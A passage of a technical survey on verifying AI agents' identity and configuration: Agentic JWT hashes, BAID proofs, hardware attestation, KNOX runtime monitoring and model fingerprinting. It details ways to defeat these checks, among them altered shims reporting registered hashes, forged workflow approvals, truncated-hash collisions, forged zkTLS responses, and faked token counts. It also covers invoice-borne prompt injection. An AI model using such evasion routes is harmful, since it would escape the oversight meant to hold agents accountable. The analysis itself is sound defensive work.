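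Neither kind would catch a change to the model itself. If the settings name `example-model-2.1` and the provider changes the weights behind that name, the client still hashes the same name. The draft also makes the settings optional. If a developer leaves them out, the company can switch to another model without changing the hash.

| Change | Shallow hash | Deep hash |
|---|---|---|
| One word of the prompt | changes | changes |
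| A tool's description | changes | changes |
| A registered temperature setting | changes | changes |
| The logic in a tool's own code | same | changes |
| A comment or the layout in a tool's code | same | same |
| A helper function that the tool calls | same | same |
| The weights behind an unchanged model name | same | same |
| A hidden instruction in an invoice | same | same |

The draft's sample code for deep hashing removes comments and standardizes the layout, so a developer can tidy a tool's code without registering the tool again. But it reads only the source of the tool function itself. If `pay_invoice` calls a separate function to look up the supplier's account number, somebody could change that function without changing the deep hash. The client also can't deep-hash a tool that runs on another company's server, because it doesn't have the source.

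Shallow hashing has a similar gap. The sample code ignores parameters with names such as `config`, `tags` and `metadata`, which agent frameworks often add for their own use, so a tool keeps the same hash when a developer moves it to another framework. But if `pay_invoice` gained a real parameter called `metadata` that could change where the money goes, the sample code would ignore that too.

The hidden instruction doesn't change the hash because the hash covers a prompt template, the fixed text with gaps for values such as a user's question or a tool's output. The invoice fills one of those gaps. Goswami acknowledges that software has difficulty telling legitimate values from injected instructions. He describes a way to allow only the legitimate values, but says it still needs testing across a range of real situations.

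### Two recipes that give different digests

The client and the issuer get the same hash only if they hash exactly the same bytes. The configuration is in JSON, a text format that can represent the same data in many ways, for example with the fields in a different order or with different spacing. A canonical encoding specifies a single way to write the data.

The draft requires a standard canonical encoding, RFC 8785. It then gives sample Python code that works differently. For a simplified agent with a short prompt, a temperature of 0.0 and no tools, the inputs to the hash would be as follows, with the written rule first and the Python code second:

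```
{"agent_id":"invoice-payer","configuration":{"temperature":0},"prompt_template":"Pay up to €500.","tools":[]}

{"config": {"temperature": 0.0}, "id": "invoice-payer", "prompt": "Pay up to \u20ac500.", "tools": []}
```

The written rule and the Python code use different field names and write zero and the euro sign differently. The Python code also puts spaces after colons and commas. Any one of these differences would produce an unrelated digest, so the two never match. They would also differ for an agent with tools, because the written rule hashes a structured list of each tool's parameters, while the Python code hashes the function's signature as a line of text.

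The Python code also removes blank lines and indentation from the prompt before hashing it, which the written rule doesn't include. This avoids false alarms when a file moves between Windows and Linux, but it also hides some changes that could matter to a model, such as a change in the indentation that shows which rule an exception belongs to.

The draft presents both recipes as binding. If the company's shim followed one and the issuer followed the other, the mismatch would show up by the first token request, and the agent would get no token. That is inconvenient but safe. The greater risk is in an investigation, where someone who hashes a saved prompt with the wrong recipe will get a mismatch and may conclude that the company supplied a false prompt.

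The draft also has a smaller inconsistency in how it writes the digest. Token requests must prefix the digest with `sha256:`, but the sample registration record stores the digest alone. An issuer that compared the two strings literally, as the sample code does, would reject a correct hash. The June 2026 version keeps all of this.

### Hashes that the client reports about itself

At registration, the issuer receives the whole configuration and computes the hash itself. When the agent later requests a token, the issuer receives only a hash and has to trust that the client computed it correctly. If someone changes the running agent's prompt and also changes the shim to send the registered hash, the request looks the same as one from the unmodified agent.

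The registered hash is easy to find. Every token contains it in readable form, so it ends up in the logs of every service the agent uses. Anyone with the original configuration can also compute it, and for an open-source agent that may be everyone. The draft requires issuers to take the same time to compare hashes whether or not they match, so that attackers can't work out the registered value from response times, even though every token already contains that value.

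Goswami adds several other protections. Each stops some attackers, but none stops altered code inside the client.

| Protection | Whom it stops | Why altered client code gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| An application credential with each token request | an outsider who knows only the hash | the application already holds the credential |
| A check of which agent in the program is asking | an agent that claims another's identity through an honest shim | the check runs inside the same program |
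| A hash of the shim itself | nobody who can change what the shim sends | the altered shim can report the official hash |
| Proof that the agent holds its private key | a thief who has copied only the token | the altered code can use the key |

The shim's hash has the same weakness as the agent's. In Goswami's paper, the shim sends its own hash in a header, and the issuer compares it with a list of official releases. He calls this self-attestation and makes it optional. The check can reveal that a company accidentally installed an outdated version, but a malicious shim can send the hash of an official release. The draft's security section lists the shim's integrity as a protection but doesn't specify how anyone would check it.

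Proof of possession, the draft's form of key binding, prevents misuse of a stolen token only if the payment service requires the proof. The draft is inconsistent about whether the service must check it, since one passage makes the check optional and another recommends it. The draft also requires every token to contain a public key but makes creating the key pair at registration optional. The proof covers only the agent's request to the payment service, not the request to the issuer for a token. An attacker who stole the application's credential could therefore send the issuer a known hash and get a token in the invoice payer's name, but could not use that token at a service that requires the proof.

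One threat in the draft is an attacker who copies an agent's source code and builds a malicious agent with the same hash. The draft proposes to defend against this by comparing the hashes and checking the shim, but comparing hashes can't help when they are identical. The paper relies more sensibly on the application credential, which an outsider with a copy of the source code wouldn't have.

An attacker may not need to alter the shim, because the agent's program could add a sentence to the registered prompt after the shim hashes it and before sending it to the model. Even an unaltered shim checks only when the agent needs a token, so a change to the prompt can go unnoticed until the current token expires, much as a change of model can under McGuinness's profile.

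To rule out altered client code, the issuer would need independent evidence of which program is running. Goswami's paper mentions hardware attestation as an optional extra but does not develop it.

### Workflow steps and chain hashes

Agentic JWT can also tie a token to one step of a registered workflow. The invoice payer's workflow might be to read the invoice, check the supplier, get a person's approval and then pay. When the agent requests a token to pay, the issuer checks that the agent has completed the required earlier steps, including the approval.

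The issuer learns which steps are complete from a list in the client's request, so an altered client could add an approval that nobody gave. It could also skip the check, because workflow checking is off unless a field in the same request turns it on. A diagram in Goswami's draft shows the user approving a step directly with the issuer, but under the draft's written rules the issuer checks only the client's list. A payment service could partly protect itself by refusing tokens that don't name a workflow step, but a false approval would still get through.

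Two further hashes in the token record which agents passed the task along and which steps were completed. For the first hash, the client's list of agent names is joined into one string, such as `coordinator|invoice-reader|invoice-payer`. The issuer hashes this string with SHA-256 and keeps only the first 16 of the 64 hexadecimal digits, or 64 of the 256 bits.

This makes deliberate collisions much easier. Finding two inputs with the same full digest would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. With 64 bits it takes about 2³², or 4.3 billion, which one fast graphics card can compute in about half a second at 10 billion hashes a second. A malicious developer who could register agents under any name could search for two chains with the same hash, then register the names in both. If one chain made a fraudulent payment, the developer could claim that the other had made it.

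Matching a chain that is already in somebody's log is harder. It takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which would take 58 years on the same card or three weeks on 1,000 of them. Accidental collisions are not a practical concern. If a company has 50 agents and three of them come before the invoice payer in a chain, there are 125,000 possible chains, and the probability that any two share a hash is less than one in two billion.

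The more immediate problem for an investigator is that a hash isn't readable. The tokens in Goswami's earlier paper listed the agents by name. The draft replaces the names with the shortened hash, so the investigator has to get the chain from the issuer's records or try combinations of known agents until one matches. A computer can try 125,000 combinations almost instantly, but the investigator needs a complete list of the agents' names.

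The draft is also unclear about what to hash. In one example, the client's list ends with the agent requesting the token. In another, the list ends with the agent before it, and the issuer adds the requesting agent's name. An issuer that applied the second rule to the first list would hash `invoice-payer` twice, so an investigator might have to try both versions.

A full-length hash would still depend on the client's list being accurate. The draft recommends that the issuer check whether each agent authorized the next, but defines no message for an agent to give that authorization. *HDP* (2026), another proposal for recording delegation, uses an append-only chain that several parties sign. Adding a false entry to that chain would require a signature, whereas an Agentic JWT client can write a different list of names.

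### The evaluation in the companion paper

Goswami tested his prototype on a system that finds and fixes vulnerable software packages in a code repository. A supervisor agent directs three others. The planner looks up known vulnerabilities, the classifier works out which kind of packages the repository uses, and the patcher changes the code. GitHub doesn't support Agentic JWT, so a proxy checked the tokens and passed requests on to GitHub and to a public vulnerability database.

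Goswami ran the same attack scenarios twice, first with agents that used ordinary OAuth tokens obtained with the application's credential, and then with agents that used Agentic JWT. He based the scenarios on 12 threats, including stolen tokens, impersonated agents, altered prompts, skipped workflow steps, excessive permissions and prompt injection. He reports that the attacks worked with ordinary tokens and that Agentic JWT blocked all the threat requests.

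The paper doesn't report results for individual attacks or the number of attempts, and leaves the full results to a later journal article. It also doesn't say whether any attacker altered the shim to send the registered hash, which is the most important test of the scheme. Without these details, the 100% figure shows only that the prototype refused the requests Goswami tried.

The comparison also changed several things at once. In the after phase, each agent had its own identity, permissions, key and configuration hash, and was subject to workflow checks. Separate permissions alone would stop the classifier from changing code, and a standard OAuth setup with a separate client for each agent could provide them. The experiment therefore can't show how much the configuration hash contributed.

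Some of the protection probably applies after an injection has succeeded. *HDP* describes Agentic JWT as a way to limit how far an agent's powers can grow once it acts on injected instructions. For example, if injected instructions lead the classifier to ask to write code, the issuer can refuse because the classifier's registered step doesn't include writing. But the patcher's token and hash are both still valid if a malicious file persuades it to make a harmful change within its normal step.

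Goswami puts the added time below one millisecond in the paper's abstract and below two in its introduction. In the draft, he says that issuing a token takes about 4.3% longer than in standard OAuth. He shows no measurements for any of these figures. If all three describe the same operation, a standard OAuth token must take less than about 23 milliseconds to issue, since 4.3% of 23 milliseconds is roughly one millisecond.

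The 4.3% increase per token also leaves out the larger number of tokens. Three of the four agents in the experiment call outside services. If each worked continuously with 300-second tokens, together they would need 36 tokens an hour, compared with one if they shared an ordinary one-hour token. Workflow checks could raise the number further, because each step needs its own token. Other designs with short-lived tokens also need more of them, and Goswami acknowledges this overhead, but the number of tokens is likely to matter more than the 4.3% increase for each one.

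### Using the hash in an investigation

A configuration hash is most useful against honest mistakes. Suppose an engineer edits the invoice payer's prompt on a server and forgets to tell anyone. The shim is unaltered, so it reports the new hash, and the agent loses access when its current token expires. The company learns within minutes that the agent is running an unapproved prompt.

This works only if new prompts go through some review before they are registered. Goswami suggests automating registration as part of the software release process, because developers change prompts often. If that process registers everything it releases, it will register harmful changes too. The company would still have a dated record of a harmful change, but the issuer would not have stopped it.

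The hash can also help after a payment has gone wrong. Suppose the invoice payer sends €4,000 to a fraudster, and the company produces a prompt that told the agent to check bank details first. The investigator hashes the saved configuration with the issuer's method and compares the result with the hash in the payment service's log. If they match, the agent presented this configuration when it got the token. The company can't have added the instruction after the fraud, because the payment service already had the hash. The match doesn't prove that the model received this prompt.

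This works only if someone kept the prompt. The draft lets issuers keep old registrations but doesn't require it, and one of its two descriptions of a registration record leaves out the prompt. The investigator could use the registration identifier in the token to find the right record, if that record still existed. If neither the issuer nor the company has a copy of the prompt, the investigator can only test guesses against the hash.

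## BAID and hardware attestation: proving which program is running

A build hash in a token identifies a program but does not prove that it is the one running. Agentic JWT and SPIRE both get their hashes from software that the operator or an intruder on the machine could alter. To know which program paid an invoice, an investigator needs a measurement that neither the agent nor its operator can easily fake.

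One possible way to prove which program is running is a zero-knowledge proof of execution, a mathematical proof that a particular program produced a certain output from certain inputs. Researchers have built a prototype of this approach for agents, called BAID. Another way is hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a report about the software it loaded. Apple already uses this in a service for iPhone users.

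### Proofs of execution

A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) describes its three parts: a guest program, a prover that runs it, and a verifier that checks the proof. As the program runs, the prover fills in a table called an execution trace. For a program that adds tax to an invoice and compares the total with a spending limit, a simplified trace might be:

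| Step | Instruction | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | load the net amount | | 400 |
| 2 | load the tax | | 84 |
| 3 | add | 400, 84 | 484 |
| 4 | compare with the limit | 484, 500 | within the limit |

Each row must contain the instruction the program has at that point, the result of an addition must equal the sum of its inputs, and later rows must use the results of earlier ones. The prover turns these rules into equations between polynomials. If someone changes 484 to 48, at least one equation fails. The encoding spreads that error so widely that a verifier who checks a few random points will almost certainly find it.

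The verifier therefore needs only a digest of the program, called a program commitment, along with the public inputs, the output and the proof. It doesn't have to run the program again or see the whole table. The prover can keep other inputs secret, which is why the proof is called "zero-knowledge".

Someone who steals a signing key can sign for any program but cannot prove that the registered program did something it didn't do. The verifier still has to trust the people who wrote the zkVM. If they left out a rule, such as the one that checks addition, a dishonest prover could enter a false sum and still produce a valid proof.

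### BAID's registry and its three kinds of proof

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines such proofs with a face check and a public registry. The registry is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. Alice first proves, without revealing her name, that an approved institution has verified her identity. She then registers her agent. The agent's entry lists its program commitment, its roles, her user identifier and a hash of its configuration.

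The registry keeps dated versions of each entry and a record of agents that Alice removes. Anyone can read BAID's registry, whereas with SPIRE an investigator has to get the history of a registration from the company that runs the agent. However, an entry describes a program and its configuration, so two running copies of one agent have the same identifier.

When the agent deals with a payment service, it produces these proofs:

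1. A camera takes a picture of the user, and a neural network reduces the face to 128 numbers. The agent proves that they are close enough to the numbers stored when Alice set it up.
2. The agent proves that its configuration has the hash in the registry.
3. For each turn of its work, it proves that the registered program handled the model's response, called the right tool and updated its record of the session correctly.

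Each new proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can leave out or reorder a turn. The service checks only the latest proof, then separately checks a permission that Alice signed.

Lin and colleagues measured a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory.

| Stage | Running the program | Making the proof | Checking the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
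| Face check | 9 ms | 15.00 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration check | 13 ms | 31.35 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.14 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.68 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.29 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

The five proofs take 162 seconds in total, more than half the life of a 300-second token. A faster machine would shorten this, but an agent that makes dozens of small requests a minute couldn't prove each one before sending it. The method is better suited to a few large payments, or to proofs that the agent makes afterwards for an auditor.

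The proofs also get larger. According to an appendix to the paper, their size is constant at 150 to 250 KB, but in the measurements each stage adds about 250 KB. At that rate, a session of 100 turns would end with a proof of about 25 MB.

Registering an agent uses 507,763 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, and updating an entry uses 128,837. At an assumed 10 billionths of an ether per unit and $3,000 per ether, registration costs about $15 and an update about $4. This is affordable for each new version of a program, but registering 5,000 sessions separately would cost a platform about $76,000.

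### What a BAID proof leaves out

The zkVM proves what the agent's code does with the model's response, but not inference, the computation that produces the response. Inference runs on another company's servers, where the agent sends its prompt. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes BAID as a "full-inference zkVM" that takes about 120 seconds. That figure is close to the table's 116 seconds for three turns, which doesn't include inference.

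Proving that a particular model produced an output is possible but slow. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a system that took 88.3 seconds to prove one result from VGG-16, an image-recognition network with 15 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Large language models have billions of parameters and run once for every word or part of a word they write. Newer proof systems are faster, but a payment service is still unlikely to wait for a proof of a large model's whole answer.

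BAID uses zkTLS, a way of proving facts about an encrypted web connection, to show that a response came from the model's provider. The agent proves that the provider's certificate was valid and that the response decrypts correctly under the connection's keys. Lin and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to break the encryption to substitute a false response.

That conclusion is wrong if the attacker controls the agent's machine, which the paper's threat model allows. The provider signs only the opening of the connection. After that, both sides protect their messages with shared keys, so the agent's machine can write a false response and protect it with the same keys. Some zkTLS designs prevent this with a third party that holds part of the keys or relays the encrypted traffic, but the paper's protocol has no such party.

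The face check has a similar problem. Its formula requires only that two sets of numbers be similar, which any set and its copy would satisfy. According to the text, one set comes from the agent's configuration, but no formula requires this. Even if the program enforces it, the configuration file contains Alice's stored face data, so someone who copies the file could submit those numbers as if they came from a new picture, and they would match perfectly.

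Alice's own signing key is another weak point because it controls her registry entries. Anyone who stole it could register a harmful program in her name and produce valid proofs for it. The registry would show when the new program appeared, which could help Alice dispute the payments.

A BAID proof can still be useful after a prompt injection. If an invoice contained a hidden instruction, the proof would still be valid, because the registered program processed the invoice correctly. But each turn's proof includes a digest of the session so far, including what the tools returned. If somebody kept the full record, an investigator could check it against the digest and find the instruction in the invoice.

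### How a chip measures software

Hardware attestation is much faster because the processor only hashes the software and signs the result. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published in January 2023, gives names to the parties involved. McGuinness uses "attester" for a party that vouches for an instance, but in RATS the attester is the machine being examined.

| RATS role | In the invoice example | What it supplies |
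|---|---|---|
| Attester | the server that runs the invoice payer | signed evidence of its software |
| Endorser | the chip's manufacturer | assurance that the chip measures and signs properly |
| Reference value provider | the agent's developer | the digests of approved software |
| Verifier | an attestation service | a judgment on the evidence |
| Relying party | the OAuth issuer | the decision to grant a token |

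An attestation of the invoice payer could work as follows:

1. When the server starts, code built into the hardware hashes the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, before running it.
2. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the invoice payer. No layer can alter the record of its own digest.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random value that it uses only once.
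4. The server signs the digests and the nonce with an attestation key that the chip protects.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate for the key, and the nonce. It compares the digests with the approved values.
6. The issuer receives the verifier's result and decides whether to grant the token.

The nonce stops the server from sending an old report after somebody has changed its software. If the verifier and the issuer are different parties, they have to agree on who creates the nonce and who checks it. An IETF draft of May 2026 describes two arrangements. The issuer can send its own nonce to the verifier, or the verifier can copy the nonce from the evidence into its result for the issuer to check.

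What an attestation proves also depends on who chose the approved digests. If the platform supplied them itself, a successful attestation shows only that the server ran a program the platform had approved. In a dispute with the platform, Alice's company would want an auditor to have examined that program.

The IETF describes two ways for a service to get the attestation result. In the passport model, the server gets the result from the verifier and shows it to one service after another. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the service, which sends it to the verifier. The background-check model is better for investigators because the service can keep the original evidence. In the passport model, the service sees only the result, so it has to ask the verifier what it checked, and the result may be old.

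### Entity Attestation Tokens

Attestation evidence can travel in a JSON Web Token, like an ordinary agent credential. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define the standard claims, and McGuinness's instance profile uses this format for its `agent_runtime` claim. Several of the claims could help an investigator:

| Claim | Contents |
|---|---|
| `eat_nonce` | the verifier's random value |
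| `manifests` | the manufacturer's description of installed software |
| `measurements` | what a process on the machine found when it examined the software |
| `measres` | whether each measurement matched its approved value, failed to match, was missing, or was never compared |
| `dbgstat` | whether tools that can inspect or change the system's memory are on |
| `bootseed` | a value that distinguishes one start-up from another |

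A manifest describes the software as its maker supplied it. It could be accurate even if somebody later replaced the program, so an investigator shouldn't treat it as a measurement. If `dbgstat` is missing, the machine hasn't reported whether debugging was on, so an investigator can't assume it was off.

Lundblade and colleagues also set no minimum level of security. Some machines protect the attestation key in special hardware, while others may rely on simple software defences. A valid signature on an attestation token is strong evidence only if the verifier knows how the machine protects the key.

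Until recently, the standard had only one specified format for measurements, and it did not suit software that loads before there is a file system. Frost, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Measured Component*, added another in July. Each entry has a name and a value, usually a digest, and can include a version and the keys of those who approved the software. The invoice payer's entry might be:

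```
name       invoice-payer
version    3.2.0
digest     sha-256, 9c41…e07b
authority  digest of the auditor's public key
```

This gives the build hash a standard place in the evidence and a name that stays the same across versions. Under McGuinness's profile, the payment service may still never receive the hash. Frost and colleagues also warn that names and versions can give an attacker useful information about a machine.

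### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests from Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, and it uses attestation to protect people's data. According to Converge Digest, every PCC server presents an attestation to the user's device, which can compare the measurements in it with a public log of Apple's software. Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

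The public log limits what Apple can do unnoticed. If the list of approved builds were private, Apple could approve a special build that copied one person's requests, and that person's phone would accept it. If phones accept only builds in the public log, Apple has to publish any such build where researchers can find it.

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024. Until June 2026 it ran only on Apple's chips in the company's own data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple then extended it to Google Cloud, on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips, for its most demanding work, including tasks in which a model uses tools. Apple said in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that these servers would gain the full set of protections gradually during the summer preview. It promised to publish all the software in binary form and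 to release more technical detail later in the year.

The Google servers also have a hardware safeguard, an append-only ledger of every machine in the PCC fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two keys or certificates from independent vendors. Apple has commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares PCC servers for use.

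Attestation shows which build is running, but that build can have flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a flaw in PCC that Apple paid a researcher $150,000 for finding. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports that the researcher exploited an error in a check at server start-up, wrote files with the highest privileges, and diverted data connected with AI requests to his own machine. An investigator who knows the exact build can check whether it had a known flaw, but a match with the public log doesn't show that the build is free of flaws.

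PCC also provides little evidence of what an agent did, because Apple designed it to keep no user data after a request. A saved attestation could identify the software that handled Alice's request, but the server would have no record of the request itself. The attestation goes to Alice's device, and Apple's announcement describes no way for an outside service, such as a shop or bank, to make the same check.

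Google's Private AI Compute is a similar system. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. The system has so far erased all context after each task, but Google plans to add encrypted memory that lasts between sessions. Two users' assistants could then run the same measured software and behave differently because of what they remember.

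### From a build hash to source code

Suppose the payment service has a reliable attestation that the invoice payer's digest was `9c41…e07b`. The company says this was version 3.2.0 and hands over source code that checks every supplier's bank details. The investigator compiles the code and gets a different digest.

The company may have supplied the wrong code, or the digests may differ only because of how the program was built. Compilers and packaging tools often record the build time or the names of folders on the developer's computer, or add files in whatever order the disk returned them. Compiling the same source at 14:00 and again at 14:01 can therefore produce two programs that behave identically but have unrelated digests.

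A reproducible build removes these differences. The developer fixes the versions of the compiler and every library, and replaces values that change, such as the time, with constants. Anyone who follows the same instructions then gets exactly the same file. If the investigator's digest is `9c41…e07b`, the source code is the right one, and a programmer can read it to see whether the bank check is there.

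Without a reproducible build, the hash still identifies the compiled file, or binary, but outsiders can't confidently connect that binary to any source code. They can study the binary, as Apple invites researchers to do with PCC, but this is slower than reading source code and makes a hidden function easier to miss. A company could instead have its build service sign a statement that the binary came from specific source code. This is easier to arrange than a reproducible build, but the investigator then has to trust the build service.

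BAID's program commitment has the same limitation, because it is also a digest of compiled code. Even a reproducible build leaves some doubt, since a compromised compiler could insert the same hidden function each time. Comparing results from independently built compilers can reduce that risk.

### Changes after start-up

A start-up measurement describes the program as it was loaded. If the invoice payer starts at 09:00 and an attacker exploits a flaw to change its memory at 14:10, a report at 14:15 could still contain the original digest. Restarting and measuring the agent more often would shorten the time that reports could be out of date. But a hidden instruction in an invoice doesn't change the program, so measuring it again wouldn't reveal the instruction.

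*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) addresses this by checking each action as well as the program. KNOX is designed for regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which authorities can examine an AI system before its release. The agent's control program and its model run in trusted execution environments, areas of a processor or graphics chip that isolate a program from the rest of the machine.

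Before the agent starts a task, KNOX turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls, permitted system operations and applicable regulations. A monitor compares each action with this list and blocks any that don't fit. KNOX records every action and verdict in a hash chain, in which each entry depends on the one before, and uses the hardware's attestation to let outsiders verify the record.

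If Alice asked the agent to read and pay an invoice, the list might contain `ReadInvoice` and `PayInvoice`. A hidden instruction to email her customer list would fail because `SendEmail` isn't listed. An instruction to pay a different account would be harder to stop, since the agent would still make the expected calls in the expected order. KNOX also records how data moves between actions, so an investigator might be able to trace the account number back to the invoice.

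Duddu and colleagues tested a prototype on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, and report that attestation added less than 1% to the running time. The checks against privacy regulations use a second language model as a judge, which can make mistakes. The hardware can help show that the judge approved an action, but not that the approval was correct.

### Relayed reports

A report can be genuine and fresh but come from the wrong machine. Suppose a dishonest platform runs the approved invoice payer on machine A and a modified copy on machine B. When the verifier sends B a nonce, B forwards it to A. Machine A signs a correct report, and B returns it as its own.

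The usual remedy is key binding, in which the signed report includes the instance's public key. An IETF draft of June 2026 defines a standard way to do this, including a claim about how the machine protects the key. If the issuer binds the token to that key, B can't use the token without A's help.

Ganesan proposes a stricter scheme for agents in the cloud, in which a key service releases the agent's keys only after the attestation matches an expected measurement, so a modified copy never receives them. He has not yet built a full implementation.

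Both methods fail if the approved program signs whatever another machine sends it. The modified copy on B could then compose a fraudulent payment and have A sign it. Before approving the invoice payer, an auditor should check that it signs only requests it has composed itself.

### Extracted attestation keys

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that extracted attestation keys from processors made by major manufacturers. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report that any approved program is running, even on an ordinary computer with no protection. The signature and certificate will pass the verifier's checks until the manufacturer or the verifier stops accepting the key. The manufacturers generally responded that these protections were not designed to withstand attackers with physical access to the machine.

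The agent designs by Duddu and colleagues and by Ganesan also put physical attacks out of scope. This matters most when the server's owner is the party under suspicion. If Alice's company accuses a platform of running a modified agent, and the platform keeps its own servers, the platform has the physical access that an attack requires. If the platform rents servers from a large cloud company, an attacker would first have to get past that company's physical security.

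Apple requires keys from independent vendors, which makes an attack harder because one extracted key shouldn't be enough. Its hardware ledger should also expose a forged report that names a machine outside the fleet. A payment service that receives an ordinary attestation from an unknown agent would have neither protection.

If the payment service stored an attestation report with its own nonce in March, and an attacker extracted the key in June, the March report is still good evidence. But the extraction may not be discovered until much later, so an investigator may not know which reports to distrust.

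### Models on another company's servers

A company that runs its own model can hash the model's weights (its parameters) and include the digest in the attestation. KNOX does this with models whose weights are public, so anyone can download them and check the digest.

Most companies that use a hosted model can't do the same because they don't have the weights, and attesting their own servers doesn't show which model the provider ran.

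The provider could attest its own servers and publish one digest for each model version. Customers couldn't calculate the digest themselves, but they could check that it stayed the same. If a bank approved version 2.1 in March, a different digest for that version in April would show that the provider had replaced the weights. Without attestation, the bank would have to rely on the provider's claims and whatever it could learn from the model's answers.

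## Fingerprinting: testing which model is behind an agent

Fingerprinting uses a model's answers as evidence of which model wrote them, without the provider's help. It relies on differences in the words models choose, how they split text into pieces, and the probabilities they give to each possible next word. It can test whether an agent uses the model named in its signed token, or suggest which model an agent uses when it has no credential.

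Most fingerprinting methods work only if the tester can question the model directly. Alice's company can do this by sending its model provider hundreds of questions and studying the answers. A payment service can't, because it sees only the requests an agent chooses to send.

### Asking the model

Asking a model to identify itself is an obvious but unreliable test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually gave only their family and developer, and answered questions about technical details such as their size correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also tell a model to lie. When the researchers gave three other companies' models a system prompt saying they were Meta's LLaMA, the models became much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

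### Counting tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The program that splits the text, called a tokenizer, usually differs between model families, so the same question may be 27 tokens for one model and 31 for another. Providers often report the token count because they charge by the token.

Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, makes this the central test of a protocol for models whose developers hide their identity. His main case was Ox Alpha, which appeared on the model marketplace OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 with no developer's name. Users made about 300 attempts to get it to identify itself, and none produced a credible answer. The protocol has four stages:

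1. Find archived copies of the model's listing from its launch, because the details may change later.
2. Compare those details with the marketplace's other models.
3. Compare token counts with the remaining candidates.
4. Check the model's behaviour, such as what it knows and whether it can read images.

Of the marketplace's 422 models, only 48 had the same limit on input length as Ox Alpha. Six of those also had the same output limit, and three of the six had the same reasoning settings. Those three seem to have been Ox Alpha itself and two listings for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Xi reports that a final filter on input types left a single model. But Ox Alpha's listing included video and GLM-5.3's didn't, so the remaining model was probably Ox Alpha itself.

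The token counts were stronger evidence. A reported count covers the user's question and any hidden system prompt. If two services use the same tokenizer, the difference between their counts should therefore be the same for every question. Xi later compared his saved counts for Ox Alpha with those for GLM-5.3-Flash:

| Question | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
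| Short, English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long, Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long, English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

Short questions alone can mislead. On three of them, an unrelated model called Step-3.7-Flash also differed from Ox Alpha by 75 tokens, but over a set of 20 questions that included longer ones, the difference ranged from 69 to 77. A rule that used only the short questions would have accepted three unrelated models, all of which the 20-question set ruled out.

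On 26 August, Zhipu confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi's files from three days earlier pointed to the GLM-5.3 line but not to the Flash variant. He hadn't published the prediction, so readers have to rely on the dates of his own files to know when he made it. Ox Alpha is the only anonymous model on which he completed all four stages before an official announcement. For another, Big Pickle, he couldn't get token counts and stopped at a tentative guess.

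A dishonest service can also alter the token counts it reports. In a controlled test, Xi ran a Kimi model behind a service that claimed to offer GLM-5.3 and changed the reported counts to match GLM-5.3's. The service passed the token test. Xi caught the substitution only because the model identified itself as Kimi when asked, and a system prompt like the one Cai and colleagues used might have stopped it from doing so.

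### Comparing answers with a reference model

A text classifier is a program trained to recognize each model's style. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. In their own tests, classifiers trying to distinguish a model from its quantized version, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, were 48.7% to 51.7% accurate, no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

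Statistical tests compare many of a provider's answers with those of a reference copy of the model. One such test could sometimes detect a quantized version of a large model. But when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the quantized version, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this kind of partial substitution. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, so it works only for models that anyone can download. For each answer, the auditor runs the claimed model and calculates how surprising it would find the text:

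*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer with a surprise of 58 scores 3.6 if the expected surprise under the model is 40, with a standard deviation of 5. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all their answers more or less surprising, so the test first finds the temperature at which the batch's scores average about zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one configuration, it raised an alarm if more than seven of 200 answers scored above 3.

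The researchers collected answers from 26 services they had classified as honest, and the highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers they generated from the claimed model. The table gives the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B when a substitute wrote 10% of 200 answers.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
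|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a different family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

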